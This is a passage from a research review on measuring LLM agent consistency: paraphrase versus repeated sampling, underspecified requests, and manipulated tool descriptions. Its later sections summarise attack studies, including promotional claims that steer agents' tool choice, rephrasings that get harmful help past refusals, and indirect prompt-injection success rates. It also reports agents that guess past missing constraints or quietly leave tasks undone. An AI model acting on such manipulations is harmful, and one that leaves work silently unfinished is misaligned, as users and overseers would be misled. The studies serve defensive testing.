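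Four of Yagubyan's tasks are deliberately vague, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow." On these, argument consistency fell from 0.72 to 0.52 and tool-sequence similarity from 0.89 to 0.79. We should expect this if several plans are acceptable. For the meetings task, any run that lists the calendar events passes, so an agent can vary a lot and still succeed every time.

Ambiguity and the choice of model each explain about 8% of the variation in argument consistency when their effect sizes are converted to the same scale. Yagubyan advises companies to clarify their instructions before switching models because the published effect size is larger for ambiguity, but the two published figures are on different scales. The effect of ambiguity is statistically clearer, though only four of the tasks were vague.

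A second recommendation is to compare an agent's first two tool calls with those of an earlier run, since 60% of the differences between runs began there. That figure doesn't show which runs fail. In Mehta's HotpotQA study, agreement at step 2 predicted failure with an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.60. *Last Step Matters* (2026), a study of long research tasks, concludes that early uncertainty cannot predict failure. An unusual first search may be harmless, and an agent that starts normally can still go wrong later.

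### Sampling paraphrases instead of repeats

A tester can also look for uncertainty by asking a question once in each of ten wordings, rather than ten times in the same wording, and measuring how much the answers differ. In principle, this could expose errors that repetition misses. If an agent always misreads "Friday AM", it will search the wrong date on every repeat, but it may run a different search when the request says "Friday morning".

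The idea predates most work on agents. *Self-Para-Consistency* (Chen, Wang and colleagues) proposed combining answers to several paraphrases of a question, which takes less computation than sampling many answers to one wording. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (2025) describes both using equivalent prompts and changing the temperature as ways to expose a model's uncertainty.

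In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) compared how well the two signals separated right answers from wrong ones, using 16 models and six benchmarks. They also tested a third method, which leaves the question unchanged but puts a neutral sentence on the same topic in front of it. For example, a question about how many people visited Buckingham Palace might follow a sentence about tourists at a castle. The table shows the AUROC for each method.

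| Benchmark | Repeats | Paraphrases | Neutral sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.722 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.917 |
| MMLU High School Statistics | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.597 |
| FActScore (long factual texts) | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.873 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.847 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.823 |

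Paraphrases did slightly worse than repeats on all six benchmarks. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model writing the paraphrases sometimes changed the meaning, which would cause disagreement even when the original answer was right. Adding a sentence avoids this problem because it leaves the question unchanged. The comparison also favors that method, since it uses answers to both the original and the altered prompts.

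Despite these averages, paraphrases might catch some consistent misreadings that repeats miss, while raising more false alarms elsewhere. A tester could check this by taking only the questions on which all repeats agree and seeing whether paraphrases separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

None of Wu and colleagues' tasks involve tools. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a September 2026 review, most research on uncertainty still concerns single questions and answers. No published study appears to have compared disagreement across repeated runs with disagreement across paraphrases as a predictor of failure in tool-using agents.

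The closest research is on robots. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) estimates a robot policy's confidence by combining its predictions over 20 rewordings of an instruction. The prompt for the rewordings asks for changes "as minor as possible", because the robot handles rephrasing badly. Li and colleagues measured how much OpenVLA-OFT's movements differed between paraphrases, but that policy is deterministic, so repeating one instruction in the same scene would have produced almost no disagreement to compare with the differences between paraphrases.

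Comparing the two signals on agents would be fairly simple. For each task, the tester would run the agent ten times on the original wording and once on each of ten checked paraphrases, so that both signals use the same number of runs. The tester would then calculate an AUROC for each signal, using the final state of the records to decide which runs had failed.

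## Experiments that remove information, and whether disagreement reveals the gap

The request "Cancel my subscription" doesn't include a date. An agent that receives it ten times might cancel immediately in some runs and schedule the cancellation in others, which would show a tester what the customer left out. Several methods for finding underspecified instructions assume that such disagreement reveals missing information, and that an instruction is clear if every run does the same thing. Researchers can test both assumptions by removing information from an instruction and checking whether the runs diverge. Most of these experiments use requests for short programs, because a computer can check whether two programs behave alike.

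### Finding gaps by comparing programs

*ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Write a function to sort a list of elements", which doesn't specify ascending or descending order. Its method looks for such gaps in five steps.

1. A language model writes some test inputs, and a program alters them to produce many more.
2. The model writes several programs for the same instruction.
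3. ClarifyGPT runs all the programs on the test inputs and groups those with identical outputs.
4. If there is only one group, it treats the instruction as clear and returns one of the programs. Otherwise, it shows the model a program from each group and tells it to write questions about the differences.
5. The user's answers go into the instruction, and the model writes the final program.

On MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, ClarifyGPT flagged 140 of 427 tasks as unclear. After people answered its questions, GPT-4's success rate rose from 71.0% to 80.8%. The participants could see tests with expected outputs, so they knew more about the intended program than the instruction contained. The gain is also no evidence about the 287 tasks that ClarifyGPT treated as clear.

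Jia, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements*, use the same kind of grouping in SpecFix, which rewrites unclear instructions without asking anyone. SpecFix samples 20 programs and calculates their semantic entropy,

SE = −Σ p log p,

where p is the share of programs in each group. The entropy is 0 when all 20 programs behave alike and grows as they spread over more groups. One instruction was to "swap cases of all letters, replace all vowels". Only 10% of DeepSeek-V3's programs carried out both steps in order, and the other 90% swapped the case of consonants only, which gives an entropy of 0.33 with natural logarithms. The instruction included an example that only the smaller group got right, so SpecFix reworded the text to separate the two steps. After that, all of the model's programs were correct.

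Another of their examples undermines the idea behind the method. An instruction to delete "repeating" connections from a network could mean deleting every connection that appears more than once, or keeping one copy of each. All 20 programs kept one copy, although the instruction included an example of the other reading. The entropy was 0, so ClarifyGPT's rule would have classed the instruction as clear. SpecFix detected the error only because it also checks programs against any examples in the instruction. In a test with GPT-4o, reducing disagreement alone raised the success rate by 0.9%, matching the examples alone raised it by 4.2%, and doing both raised it by 6.8%.

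The inference isn't limited to programming. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) describes it for answering questions and writing database queries. *Specifications* (2024) points out that the inference can also raise false alarms. Someone who asks for the fastest driving route may get two different routes that take the same time, even though the request was clear.

### When every program makes the same guess

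Richter and Papadakis (2026) tested the inference directly in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*. They used versions of 378 MBPP tasks that Papadakis and other researchers had made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory for an earlier study. Three coding models each wrote ten programs per task at a temperature of 0.8.

Removing information increased disagreement, as it had for the arguments in Yagubyan's vague tasks. Two programs for the same task were 2.79 times as likely to differ on a random test input as they were with the original instructions, though this figure seems to describe only Claude Sonnet 4.5. But on many tasks there was no disagreement. The table shows the share of tasks for which all of a model's programs behaved identically on the benchmark's test inputs, first among 10 programs and then among 25.

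| Model | Ambiguous | Incomplete | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.8%, 52.6% | 66.1%, 59.5% | 64.6%, 61.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 50.3%, 43.9% | 56.1%, 48.4% | 57.1%, 50.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.0%, 23.8% | 50.3%, 43.4% | 57.4%, 50.0% |

With ten programs, disagreement did not reveal the missing information in between 50.3% and 73.0% of the underspecified tasks. Some of Qwen3's results may contain a copying error, because its published success rates on incomplete tasks are identical to GPT-4.1 mini's at all four sample sizes.

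Agreement is harmful only if the programs don't do what the user wanted, so Richter and Papadakis counted the tasks on which all ten programs behaved identically and failed the original tests. They found these consistent errors on 10 to 16% of the original MBPP tasks and 23 to 55% of the underspecified ones. Consistent errors also occur in question answering.

One of these errors occurred on an original task, which asks for the maximum value in a list of mixed types. For a list containing 3, 9.5, 7 and "pear", a program that considers all numbers returns 9.5, and one that considers only integers returns 7. Claude consistently wrote programs that consider all numbers, but the benchmark's tests expect the largest integer. ClarifyGPT would find no disagreement among Claude's programs, so it wouldn't ask a clarifying question. Claude's reading is sensible, since most people would probably include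 9.5 too. The instruction doesn't mention integers, and repeating it doesn't reveal that omission.

*Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) points out that this definition of error assumes one reading is correct and the model missed it. Sometimes the user hasn't decided and either choice would be acceptable, so the paper's benchmark supplies two reference programs for each open choice. A model that always picks the same option hasn't made a mistake, but the user may still want to know that there was a choice.

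Models can also make consistent errors for reasons other than missing information. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, models agreed on a wrong program for 18 to 32% of the original tasks. That share was the same or slightly lower for the underspecified versions, so the difficulty of the problems probably explains most of these errors.

Ten samples may also be too few to reveal a less likely reading. If a model follows a second reading with probability ε, the probability that k programs all miss it is

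(1 − ε)ᵏ.

For ε = 0.1 and k = 10, this is 35%. To be 95% confident that any other reading has a probability below 1%, a tester needs about 300 matching programs per task. Richter and Papadakis estimate that this would cost over $391 for Claude on the 378 tasks, compared with $13 for ten programs per task. Some of the agreement in the table would disappear with more samples, but few companies would pay for 300 runs of every request.

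Richter and Papadakis also simulated ClarifyGPT's conversations, using GPT-4.1 mini and a second model that knew what the user wanted. On the ambiguous tasks, asking questions raised the success rate from 36.4% to 51.3%, still far below the 75.8% the model achieved with the original instructions. On 23% of the tasks, the model's first programs all made the same error, so it asked nothing. In other cases it asked questions that didn't address the main error. If two programs share a basic misreading but handle unusual inputs differently, the question will be about the unusual inputs. The conversation ends only when all the programs agree, so any remaining error is one they all share.

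### Whether rewording exposes more gaps

These experiments repeated a single wording. Different wordings might produce disagreement, but none of the studies compares repeating one wording with varying it on the same incomplete tasks. There is indirect evidence that changing the prompt can expose gaps.

Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, tested ten models on classification and multiple-choice tasks. For each task, they compared ten minimal prompts, drawn from earlier studies, with ten that also gave clear instructions and listed the possible answers. Where they couldn't find enough prompts, GPT-4o wrote the rest. On the multiple-choice tasks, accuracy varied by 20–30% across the minimal prompts but only 2–3% across the fuller ones. The models ran at temperature zero, so repeating one minimal prompt would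 have produced almost no disagreement, even though rewording it produced a lot. Adding two worked examples per answer category reduced the variation further, which fits the idea that the minimal prompts had left the task unclear.

Fuller instructions didn't always help. They lowered accuracy on AG News, a set of news items to sort by topic, and some smaller or older models did worse with them on all three classification tasks. The results also rely partly on scoring that compares the probabilities of the possible answers, a rigid method that Hua and colleagues found to exaggerate the effects of wording. The minimal prompts also left out the task description itself, unlike a customer's request to "cancel my subscription", which describes the task but omits one detail.

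Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied omissions of this smaller kind in *What Prompts Don't Say*. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three applications, such as the requirement that a travel adviser warn users about the weather. Each prompt stated ten of its application's requirements, and the researchers checked whether three models also met the other ten.

Models often met requirements that the prompt didn't state, and in 41.1% of cases they did so more than 98% of the time. They did best on formatting, at 70.7%, and worst on requirements that apply only under certain conditions, at 22.9%. Whether a model met an unstated requirement depended partly on the rest of the prompt. The standard deviation across prompts was 8.9%, more than twice as high as for stated requirements. When the researchers controlled for conflicts between requirements, it was 7.9% for unstated requirements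 and 0.8% for stated ones. The way a model fills a gap can therefore change when the surrounding text changes, although these prompts stated different requirements and so weren't paraphrases.

Updating a model can also change its guesses about unstated requirements. In 5.9% of cases, an update lowered the rate at which the model met an unstated requirement by more than 20%. Drops this large were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. After one update, GPT-4o became 48% less likely to produce text that readers could skim. A company that saw ten identical runs before such an update might get ten different ones afterward, or ten that agree on something else. Stating every requirement doesn't fully solve the problem, because accuracy on stated requirements fell by up to 19% as prompts grew longer.

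*Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) compares paraphrases with reruns more directly and finds less agreement across paraphrases. It uses about 20 questions that buyers might ask, such as which customer-management software is best. A question like this doesn't specify the buyer's needs, so missing information may contribute to the result. But some of the paraphrases change the request, for instance from "CRM" to "AI CRM".

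Giving a task to a second model may reveal more than rewording it for the first. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* cites the Orchid benchmark, in which two programs written for an ambiguous task behaved differently on 28% of inputs when one model wrote both, and on 57% when different models wrote them. The form of the output matters too. In VeriMed, a system the paper also cites, models translate requirements into formal logic instead of code, and repeated sampling does reveal disagreement.

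A tester who uses paraphrases must also keep the rewriter from adding the missing information. If a language model rewords "the maximum value" as "the largest number", the new version excludes text values, but the original didn't. If the rewriter has the same default reading as the agent, every paraphrase may spell out that reading, and the runs will agree even more. Li and colleagues' rule for robot instructions, that a paraphrase must stay as vague as the original, would prevent this.

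### Agents that carry on without the missing information

An agent can search for a missing detail, ask the user, or guess and take an action that nobody can undo. A model writing a short program usually lacks these options. In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 48 tasks, such as setting access permissions for a folder. They made each task's goal, context or constraints ambiguous, or removed them. Five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, the software that assembles a model's context and runs its tool calls.

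The table shows the average results of these 20,160 runs. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so the last column estimates how often agents would have succeeded if every question had led to a complete answer.

| Version | Task completed | Constraints obeyed | Both | Both, if questions were answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instruction | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | n/a |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
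| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

The published success rates also show how often the three runs had different outcomes. Averaged over the six underspecified versions, agents succeeded at least once in 31% of the sets of three runs and every time in 10%, so they failed every time in 69% and had mixed results in only 21%. A tester who looked only at success and failure would therefore have seen no variation in about four-fifths of the sets. Comparing the agents' tool calls would show more disagreement, because three failures can involve quite different actions.

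Missing constraints were the hardest gap to detect. When the instruction omitted a rule, agents finished the task as often as they did with full instructions, but every finished run broke the omitted rule. In one scheduling task, that rule restricted access to certain information. It would be unfair to say that the agents misread anything, but a company that forgot to state such a rule would get the same violation repeatedly, with no disagreement to reveal the problem.

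The agents rarely asked about constraints. They asked more often when they couldn't continue, which is why answers would have helped most when the goal was missing. The harness made a large difference. Agents in NullClaw asked a question in 26.6% of the underspecified runs, compared with 8.5 to 10.7% in the other three harnesses.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) found a similar pattern in tasks that involve running software systems. Agents asked more often when the request left out the target, such as which of several failed workspaces to repair, than when it left out other information, probably because they could see the candidates and ask which one the user meant. One model asked three times as often in OpenAI's Codex harness as in another, perhaps because Codex gives it a specific tool for asking. When agents stopped, they either asked a question or quietly left the task undone.

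Agents can overlook even obvious gaps. *AgentAbstain* (2026) removed the sender from a request to find an email, leaving the ungrammatical phrase "the email from about Noah Patel's birth details". The mailbox held several plausible emails, but the agent continued without asking which one was meant. Other requests used verbs such as "finalize", which could mean saving a draft or placing an order, and agents didn't mention the ambiguity.

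*Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced the task description with "xxxx" partway through recorded runs. Some agents kept acting even though they could have asked a question. Agents can evidently choose a next step from the earlier steps and the list of available actions, even when the instruction contains no information. Runs may therefore agree because the context favors one action, even if the instruction specifies very little.

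### Asking, assuming or not noticing

*AM-Bench* records whether an agent asked a question, but not whether an agent that didn't ask had noticed the missing information. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examined this for three agents that search the web and write long reports. Wen and colleagues studied 176 real cases in which researchers had added information to an unsuccessful query. The original queries most often lacked a limit on the question's scope, a technical term or a preference about the answer. Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from benchmark questions and had a model classify each agent's response.

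The table gives the results for two of the three benchmarks when all such details were missing.

| Agent | Benchmark | Asked | Stated an assumption | Showed no sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu-8B | ResearchQA | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | ResearchQA | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| Tongyi-DR | ResearchQA | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |
| DR Tulu-8B | DeepResearch Bench | 1.0% | 51.0% | 48.0% |
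| GPT-5.4 with tools | DeepResearch Bench | 12.6% | 32.6% | 54.7% |
| Tongyi-DR | DeepResearch Bench | 2.0% | 18.0% | 80.0% |

On ResearchQA, the reports' scores for covering what the original question asked fell from 0.61–0.84 to 0.22–0.33. The share of citations that supported their claims hardly changed, so a reader who checked the sources would have found little wrong.

But if an agent "showed no sign of noticing" that information was missing, the question may have seemed complete without it. One question asked about using an inhaled drug to treat bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of surgery, it became a general question about using the drug for bleeding, and the agent wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs. Its score halved because the scorer still used the original question. The shorter question is complete, and many people would answer it without asking what kind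 of bleeding the user meant.

Stating an assumption didn't improve the scores. Under three of the four kinds of omission, scores fell more for reports that stated an assumption than for reports from agents that noticed nothing. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents mostly notice the larger gaps, which are harder to fill by guessing. A stated assumption still lets the reader see at once that the report answers a different question, which the scores don't measure.

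### Training agents to ask useful questions

An agent could judge the request itself instead of waiting for its runs to disagree. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), the agent rates how underspecified the goal is before it chooses an action, and separately rates its confidence in that action. If the underspecification rating reaches 0.5, the agent must ask for clarification. The agent can therefore be sure which tool to call and still recognize that the user hasn't given a date.

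Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, argue that uncertainty alone is a poor reason to ask. Suppose an agent must choose between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers would reduce its uncertainty about the user without helping it choose, whereas asking about an arrival deadline could settle the matter. CLEAT therefore estimates the value of a question z after a conversation h as

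g(h, z) = Q(h, z) − V(h),

where Q is the expected result if the agent asks the question and V is the expected result if it continues as it normally would. Any cost of bothering the user counts against the result.

The value of asking, g, can be high even when repeated runs agree completely. Suppose half of the customers who write "end my plan" want to stop immediately and half want to use the time they have paid for. An agent that always cancels at once satisfies half of them, so V is 0.5. If asking a question would let it satisfy everyone, with a penalty of 0.05 for asking, then Q is 0.95 and g is 0.45. Ten runs would show no disagreement, even though asking would nearly double the agent's score.

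During training, CLEAT pauses a simulated conversation and continues it several times, with and without a particular question. The difference in results trains a small controller model to predict which questions are worth asking and trains the agent to use the answers. The comparison has to continue throughout training because an agent that gets better at guessing has less need to ask.

With Qwen3-4B, a small model, CLEAT correctly judged whether an instruction needed clarification in 84.0% of cases on the benchmark IN3, compared with 65.7% for the untrained model and 73.1% for INTENT-SIM, which asks for clarification when its estimated uncertainty about the user's intent passes a threshold. On simulated travel planning, CLEAT scored 63.7% and INTENT-SIM 27.6%. On airline customer service, they scored 35.0% and 33.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

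An agent can detect that information is missing and still fail to obtain it. CLEAT's questions recovered only about 68% of the missing details on IN3, weighted by importance. The controller chooses questions from a list supplied by a separate component, so it can't ask about a gap that the list doesn't cover. Training also requires users whose true goals are available to the software, and so far all of these users have been simulated.

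### What disagreement and agreement are each worth

Suppose 20 out of 100 requests leave out something important, and an agent's ten runs disagree on 8 of them. That 40% rate is within the range for underspecified MBPP tasks. Suppose the runs also disagree on 12 of the 80 complete requests, because of mistakes or harmless choices. Of the 20 requests on which the runs disagree, 8 are missing something, so disagreement raises the probability of a gap from 20% to 40%. Of the 80 on which they agree, 12 are missing something, so agreement lowers it only slightly, to 15%.

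Disagreement is therefore a good reason to reread the request, and the point where the runs diverge can suggest what to ask the customer. If some runs pass "immediately" to Paddle's cancel tool and others pass "next_billing_period", the obvious question is when the subscription should end. The disagreement alone doesn't prove that the customer left out the date, since the agent may have overlooked it.

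Agreement between runs is very weak evidence that a request is complete, because an agent can make the same guess every time. To find missing information, a tester can trace each argument value in a single run to its source. The subscription ID, for example, should come from the customer's records. If the agent passes "immediately" but none of the message, the records or the company's policy specifies when to cancel, the agent guessed.

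Wen and colleagues took a similar measurement, counting the words in their agents' web searches that did not come from the user's question, earlier searches or the documents found so far. The share of these words usually rose when the researchers removed limits on a question's scope. They suggest using this share as a sign of missing information, but haven't yet tested how reliably it separates incomplete questions from complete ones.

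## Experiments that reword the tools, and what they say about exploitation

Besides the user's request, an agent reads the name and description of every tool it can call, and it usually has no other evidence of what a tool does. The tool's provider writes this text. A company has little reason to exaggerate when describing its own billing tools, but an agent connected to a marketplace may find five weather services, each described by a provider that earns money from every call.

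### Two copies of the same tool

*Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025; originally titled *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*) describes an experiment that used 258 requests from the Berkeley leaderboard and offered the model two copies of the right tool. The copies did the same thing and took the same arguments, but one had an edited description. Each request ran twice, with the order of the copies swapped, because models favor whichever tool comes first. When the descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 called the first copy correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%, while Qwen2.5-7B never called the second.

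The table shows how often each model correctly called the edited copy and the original. Some runs called both.

| Change to the description | GPT-4.1: edited, original | Qwen2.5-7B: edited, original |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | 50.6%, 45.7% | 37.4%, 38.0% |
| Casual tone | 47.7%, 43.6% | 36.6%, 38.4% |
| Usage example added | 47.3%, 41.9% | 46.7%, 29.3% |
| Most effective promotional claim | 78.3%, 10.5% | 66.9%, 8.5% |
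| Several additions together | 75.6%, 6.2% | 69.6%, 6.2% |

Of these edits, a change of tone is the closest to a paraphrase, and it made little difference. The large effects came from adding claims that the model couldn't check. This is a different weakness from sensitivity to wording, although an attacker could exploit either.

The promotional claim worked on all ten models in a larger comparison. It had the largest effect on the reasoning model o4-mini, which correctly called the edited copy in 87.2% of cases and the original in none.

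The copies in this test were identical, so choosing the promoted one would not have harmed anyone. Users would be worse off if the promoted copy were slower, more expensive or malicious. Faghih and colleagues doubt that making models less sensitive to descriptions would be enough, because a description doesn't have to match what the tool does. They suggest also giving agents a record of how each tool has behaved in the past, but didn't test this.

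### Choosing among five providers

In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) assembled ten groups of five interchangeable real services from the marketplace RapidAPI. Each group covered one task, such as weather or translation, and had 100 requests that all five services could handle. Seven models answered each request five times, with the list of services rotated so that each came first once.

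A model with no preference would choose each service a fifth of the time. Provider bias is the distance from that even split,

δ = ½ Σᵢ |Pᵢ − 1/5|,

where Pᵢ is the share of choices that go to service i. It is 0 for an even split and 0.8 if one service gets every call. Position bias applies the same formula to places in the list.

| Model | Provider bias | Position bias |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 |
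| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.249 | 0.504 |

Blankenstein and colleagues also average the two columns, which gives 0.25 to 0.38. A model that always chose the same provider would score only 0.4, because the rotation would bring its position bias to zero, so a moderate average can still reflect a strong bias. In most groups, models either fixed on one provider or, where none stood out, relied on the order of the list. Several models also favored the same services, so a provider that one model prefers will often be chosen by others.

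Descriptions explain part of this. Swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular services changed about a third of Gemini's choices on average. The swap reversed the two services' popularity in some groups and had almost no effect in others. The number of promotional words in a description barely predicted a service's popularity, which seems to conflict with the first study. But with only 50 services, a correlation below about 0.28 could be due to chance, and counting words in existing descriptions is a much weaker test than adding a claim to one of two identical tools.

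Preferences can also come from training. Blankenstein and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B further on 3.5 million tokens of text about one language-identification service, and the model's use of that service rose from 0.6% to 12.8%.

One of the smaller experiments was an actual paraphrase test, which lightly reworded GPT-3.5's system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. The new wording changed which services the model favored, drastically in some groups, but the model was still biased.

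In the proposed remedy, a small model lists the tools that can handle the request, and a program picks one at random. For GPT-4.1 mini, this reduced provider bias from 0.338 to 0.108 and position bias from 0.422 to 0.079. The small model almost never listed an unsuitable tool, but it missed about 11% of the suitable ones. Omissions and duplicates in the list can make the random choice unfair. For example, a provider that registered the same tool five times alongside four rivals with one tool each would receive five-ninths of the calls.

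### Planted tools with a flaw

Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools*, gave agents tools that were meant to be worse than the real ones. They started from 12 working tools and made six flawed variants of each. For example, one variant returned old data, another required a credential the agent didn't have, and a third had a description that exaggerated its abilities. Eight models attempted 120 tasks, with and without these "canary" tools, for a total of 8,640 runs.

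When the tools offered included the variants chosen for each task, the average share of calls that went to canaries ranged from 1.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 37.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-5.2 was at 17.8% and GPT-4.1 at 31.1%. Tools with inflated descriptions were the only kind that the six larger models called regularly, in 21.6% of the tasks where one was present. They called the next most effective kind in 9.4%.

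Some of these choices were reasonable. In one task, the agent needed a five-day forecast for Mumbai and chose a tool that only gives forecasts for Mumbai. This counted as an error because a general forecast tool was available. An agent that picks a unit converter because it is described as more accurate also cannot know that the claim has no basis. Zhou and colleagues' misleading-tool tests in *AgentRobustBench* had a similar scoring problem.

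Agents that called more canaries also failed more tasks, with a rank correlation of −0.34 between the share of canary calls and success. This figure pools all eight models, so part of the correlation probably comes from weak models that both call more canaries and fail more tasks. Comparing each model with its own results without canaries is more informative. With canaries present, GPT-5.2's success rate fell by 11 points, while neither Claude model's fell significantly.

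Anand and Chattaraj then toned down the telltale phrases in the descriptions and repeated the test. On average, the three frontier models called tools with inflated descriptions in 7.9% of tasks before the change and 7.5% after it, and GPT-5.2 accounted for most of that average. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 57.9% to 49.2%. Its behavior was fairly stable under rewording, but it remained easy to mislead.

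### When only the interface changes

Tool descriptions also change for non-malicious reasons. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy, 2026) kept each tool's function fixed and changed what the model reads about it. The main test used Qwen3.5-9B on 300 conversations in which the model had to work out one tool call.

| Change | Loss of accuracy |
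|---|---|
| Description edited, for instance with an outdated example | 1.3 points |
| Arguments renamed or reordered | 0.7 points |
| A similar tool added to the list | 4.7 points |
| All three | 5.0 points |

The first two losses are about the size of ordinary variation, since accuracy with the unchanged interface ranged from 75.7% to 76.7% over four runs. They also don't contradict the experiments with competing tools. Each of these conversations originally came with only one tool, so a new description could not draw calls away from another.

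Chattopadhyay and colleagues also built a repair step. A program checks whether the call names an available tool and includes the required arguments, then sends any errors back to the model for correction. With all three changes applied, the repair step raised accuracy from 71.7% to 81.3%. On 200 Berkeley tasks with heavier changes, it raised accuracy from 58.0% to 80.5%, while rerunning the model without it reached only 61.0%. GPT-4o mini had lost just 2.5 points on the Berkeley tasks, so it had less to recover.

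This check does not protect against a misleading tool, because a well-formed call to the wrong tool passes. Chattopadhyay and colleagues warn that repair could even hide a malicious tool added to the list, and they advise checking where new tools come from.

### The average wording and the worst one

These experiments bear on a broader claim, that an agent whose behavior depends on wording is easier to exploit. The best argument for it concerns who chooses the words. Ordinary customers write whatever comes naturally, so a company can plan for the agent's average behavior. An attacker can try many wordings and needs only one to work. If each of 50 independent wordings triggers a bad action with probability 0.02, the probability that at least one does is

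1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64.

A tester who averaged over the same wordings would report a failure rate of 2%.

This calculation depends heavily on failures being independent across wordings. If 2% of requests instead failed under every wording and the rest never failed, trying 50 wordings would achieve no more than trying one.

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) provide data on where real models fall between these extremes in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*. They put 370 harmful requests to five chat models in five forms: the original, a paraphrase, and three other versions, two of them partly or wholly in Chinese. The table shows how often the models gave usable harmful help. The "if independent" column is calculated from each model's five separate rates, and the last column gives the share of requests that the model refused in some forms but not others.

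| Model | Original form | At least one of five forms | If independent | Mixed refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 12.4% | 26% | 15–18% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6% | 16.8% | 37% | 15–18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 20.5% | 53% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 27.8% | 42% | 38.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 25.1% | 58% | 23.5% |

Trying all five forms exposed 1.3 to 2.3 times as many failures as trying the original alone, but only about two-fifths to two-thirds as many as would be expected if failures were independent across forms. So 0.64 is probably too high for real wordings, though 0.02 is too low. No form was the most dangerous for every model. A judge model classified 82% to 94% of the rewrites of each type as keeping the original intent, and excluding the rest barely changed the results.

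Repeating the original requests would not have revealed these failures. Zhou, Yao and colleagues sent all 370 to GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 five times at temperature zero, and the repeats produced no new unsafe answers. The models also refused some harmless requests only when the form changed. Of 250 such requests, they answered the original but refused at least one new form in 6–18% of cases.

Other tests also show the gap between average and worst case. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) found that Llama-2-70B-chat scored 29 on average with a single wording, but 9 when only the worst of 11 wordings counted for each task. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) examined a guard model, which rates the safety of another model's replies. Its scores for paraphrases of a polite refusal averaged at least 0.96 out of 1, yet for some prompts a paraphrase's score differed from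 the original refusal's by more than 0.94.

Attackers can also keep trying. In a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), participants hid instructions in material that agents would read. Their success rate per attempt was 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after 139 tries against Claude and 8 against Gemini. Real participants learn from one another, so attempts aren't independent, but a 0.5% success rate still doesn't guarantee safety.

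A tester who cares about the worst case can score each task by its worst run. *BARC-Bench* (2026) runs each task five times and counts it as safe only if all five runs are safe. Using five wordings instead of five repeats would turn this into a paraphrase test.

### Agents that are consistent and still exploitable

The main objection to the claim is that an agent can behave consistently and still be exploited. When o4-mini had to choose between a promoted tool and an honestly described copy, it chose the promoted one for almost every request. An agent that always uses the first tool in its list would pass any paraphrase test, but whoever controls the list could decide which tool it uses. *GitInject* (2026) reports the same pattern in a small test of automated code review, where hidden instructions either succeeded in all ten paraphrases or failed in all ten, depending on where they appeared.

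*BiasBusters* proposes choosing at random among the suitable services. This makes an agent harder to steer, but with five suitable services, two runs of the same request pick the same one only a fifth of the time. The agent therefore scores worse on tool-sequence similarity, even though it is safer.

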